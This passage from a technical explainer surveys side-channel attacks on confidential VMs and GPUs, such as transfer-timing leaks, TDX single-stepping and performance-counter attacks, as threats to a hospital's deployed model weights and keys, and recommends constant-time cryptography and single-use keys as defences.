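Gu and colleagues say that encryption in confidential mode makes some earlier attacks more challenging. They cite *DeepSniffer* (2020), which inferred the architecture of neural networks from hints in their memory traffic, and *Hermes Attack* (2021), which reconstructed whole models by spying on PCIe. *Hermes Attack* relied on reading the data itself, which confidential mode encrypts. An attacker can still collect the sizes and times of transfers.

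**Prompts and answers.** The GPU exchanges small amounts of data with the confidential VM for each token. A host administrator could estimate an answer's length by counting these exchanges, and roughly estimate the prompt's length from the delay before the first token. Serving many conversations together makes both estimates less accurate. Lengths and times reveal almost nothing about the weights, but they might show, for example, which department was using the model heavily, so they are mainly the hospital's concern.

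Gu and colleagues measured a narrower timing leak. They recorded 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GSP over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell the two groups apart, but sizes within the smaller group were hard to distinguish. Because these are the driver's own management transfers, the team describes the risk as leaking a transfer's size or activity, not its contents.

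Side channels are more dangerous when they leak a cryptographic key than when they leak the weights directly. At 1,000 bits per second, an attack would take about a quarter of a second to leak the key *D*, but about 250 years to leak a terabyte of weights.

Several attacks on processors target secrets of this size. One technique, single-stepping, interrupts a confidential VM after every instruction, so the host can follow the program's path. If that path depends on the bits of the key, it reveals the key. Intel built a defence against single-stepping into TDX. *TDXdown* (2024) described a way around it, which Intel patched, and *TDXploit* (2025) presented new single-stepping techniques.

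Other attacks use the processor's performance counters. *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) used them against AMD's SEV-SNP, and *TELESCOPE* (2026) used counters on a neighbouring core to leak data from TDX. In *Heracles* (2025), a malicious hypervisor on an AMD server could test guesses about a VM's memory by comparing ciphertexts. The Zen 5 feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor addresses this, but only if the hospital's servers have it and the host switches it on, so the provider would have to make both a condition of release.

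The GPU has side channels too, including some in its caches, but the published attacks generally require the attacker and the victim to share a GPU. Because a confidential VM takes up a whole GPU, the administrator can't run a spying program alongside it. An attacker who breaks into the confidential VM could use these attacks, but could also read the weights directly.

Chip makers have patched or reduced some of these leaks, but side channels remain an open problem, and timing leaks are hard to eliminate from hardware that the attacker controls. The provider can protect the keys in its own software by using cryptographic libraries with constant-time code, which follows the same path and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the key is. A host that single-steps this code sees the same sequence every time. The guest image should use constant-time code wherever it handles its private key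 or *D*, and should use each private key for only one start-up so that an attacker can't combine measurements from many runs.
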